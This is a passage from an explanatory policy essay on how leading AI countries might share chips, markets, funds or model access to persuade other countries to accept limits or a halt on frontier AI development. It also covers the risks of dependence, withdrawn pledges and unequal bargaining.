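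Access to chips could be another reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would inspect frontier developers and share AI's benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries access to advanced chips only if they commit not to spread dangerous AI. This resembles the bargain in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but chips are a more definite reward than a general promise of help.

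Trade could also encourage countries to accept limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a plan in which an international body certifies that countries enforce safety standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing more promising incentives than a joint research laboratory. The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with grants.

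Giving other countries access to chips or markets costs the leaders little, because they sell the products at a profit. But access works as a reward only if the leaders can withhold it. In January 2025 ChatGPT was available in all but seven member states of the United Nations, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2. A country has no reason to accept limits in return for something it can already buy or download for free. The leaders would have to offer something better, such as lower prices or models not on general sale, or restrict products they now sell freely.

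### What governments had offered by late 2026

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries gain access to AI. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). An earlier UN report had set out voluntary ways to raise money for this purpose.

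The same month, the African Development Bank, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and partners launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to mobilise $10 billion. In October its sponsors met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that it will start with five countries.

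| Scheme | Sum | What the figure records |
|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion | A goal for the money it will mobilise |
| UN global fund on AI | $3 billion | A target announced in February 2026 |
| American partnership on AI for developing countries | $100 million | A pledge from 2024 |
| AI programmes in Africa, backed by Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation | $100 million | A commitment from 2023 |
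| US Export-Import Bank financing for AI purchases | Nearly $8 million | Financing approved from 2020 to 2023 |

Only the smallest figure covers financing approved for particular purchases. Targets and pledges show what governments and institutions hope to do, but countries bargaining over limits would want to know how much money had arrived.

These schemes are meant to help countries use AI, not to pay them for accepting limits on it. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, drawn up for the COP31 climate summit, recognises that developing countries need finance and computing power but creates no new obligations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. China is also courting developing countries. It launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July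 2026 with 29 signatories, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

Access may also be worth less than it seems. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises findings by the UN's scientific panel on AI in November 2026. The panel found that models perform much worse in many languages than in English, and that in some languages people can get around their safety protections more easily. It also found that AI built for specific tasks had already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Dennis and colleagues recommend sharing such applications immediately because they pose fewer security risks than general models.

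### What is left to share during a halt

A halt would remove some of the benefits these proposals plan to share. Models one to three generations old make a good reward only while companies keep building newer ones for their own customers. If progress stops, the leaders' best models will soon be the ones everybody already uses. Profits high enough to trigger the Windfall Clause would also be unlikely, because they would probably have to come from systems the halt would prevent.

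Resources would also be harder to share, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts both chips and research on training methods. A country that received chips could use them to run existing models but not to train a new one above the cap.

Access to existing models would therefore be the main benefit left to share. Companies could run these models for people in poorer countries on computers that would otherwise have trained new ones. This would carry less security risk than sharing newer models, because governments would already have decided to leave the existing ones in use. Countries that adopt AI slowly could also catch up while frontier models were not advancing. But many would first need wider access to electricity and the internet. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent of people were online in 2023.

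### A rough comparison of scale

The Multilateral Fund, which helped developing countries give up CFCs, is probably the largest fund ever set up to compensate countries for accepting limits on a technology. A fund for AI would have to be larger, and an estimate for one region gives some idea of how much. The International Monetary Fund thinks AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over the next decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

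| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the region's economy | About $2 trillion, ignoring other growth | $2 trillion a year |
| Gain from AI after ten years | 4 percent, the IMF's estimate | $80 billion a year |
| Part of the gain lost in a halt | One quarter, a guess | $20 billion a year |
| Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 | $695 million, spread evenly | $232 million a year |

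By the tenth year, the region's annual loss would be about 86 times the Fund's annual budget for all developing countries and more than four times the $4.5 billion the Fund has granted since 1991. The weakest assumption is that the region would lose a quarter of the gain under a halt. If existing models could provide 95 percent of the gain, the loss would be $4 billion a year, still 17 times the Fund's budget. The loss would be smaller in the early years because the gain would take a decade to build up. In a more optimistic projection, which UNDP cites, the African Development Bank estimates that Africa could gain up to $1 trillion from AI.

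African countries might accept less than full compensation from donors for their loss, because they would also be safer if a halt prevented a catastrophe. A fund that followed the Multilateral Fund's rule against paying for hoped-for profits would cover little of the $20 billion.

Access could also cost donors less than it is worth to recipients. Suppose an AI account costs $1 a month to run and is worth $5 a month to its user. Providing 100 million accounts for a year would cost $1.2 billion and bring $6 billion in benefits. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer cash to goods of the same value, because they can spend it on anything. But in this example, $1.2 billion in cash would be worth only a fifth as much to recipients as the accounts.

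### Dependence, broken promises and unequal bargaining

A country that uses a foreign model throughout its hospitals and tax offices would struggle to run them if the provider cut off access. Dennis and colleagues warn that an AI leader could wait until another country depended on its technology and then threaten to withdraw it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect current approaches to reinforce American and Chinese power. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but often missed out on the resulting products. At the UN in September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", Dunya News reported.

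Supporters reply that sharing can include training, local computing power and models that people can download. These protect the recipient because nobody can take them back, but this also makes them risky to share. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to get the benefits of wide access without spreading dangerous capability. Downloadable versions of older or narrow models, whose risks are better understood, might be a reasonable compromise.

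A later government may also withdraw a promise, a problem that even well-established funds face. The Global Fund (2026), which funds work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had received 86 percent of the adjusted pledges from its seventh round by March 2026. For the eighth round, the United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025). A country that had given up AI development in return for such a pledge would have lost nearly a quarter of its payment even though it had broken no rule.

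Treaties and deposits with third parties would make it harder for a country to stop sharing benefits. Dennis and colleagues also discuss having an international body buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A later government could easily leave a payment out of its budget, but to end this arrangement it would have to confiscate shares that the body already owned. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that none of this might bind a country that AI had made too powerful to fear retaliation. Recipients therefore have good reason to ask for as much as possible in advance.

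The weaker side may also have to accept a poor deal. A UN advisory body found that the G7 countries had joined all seven of the international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries had joined none. Dennis and colleagues worry that leaders could restrict products that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets could bargain for better terms. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. Poorer countries could also insist on an equal vote over the money, as they have in the Multilateral Fund.

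The bargain also faces a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have created. If so, a government that withholds medical AI until another country signs a treaty is setting conditions on something it already has a duty to share. The objection is weaker against conditions that prevent harm, since a right to benefit from AI need not include a right to build a dangerous system. It is stronger when a country leading in AI demands diplomatic support or exclusive contracts in return.
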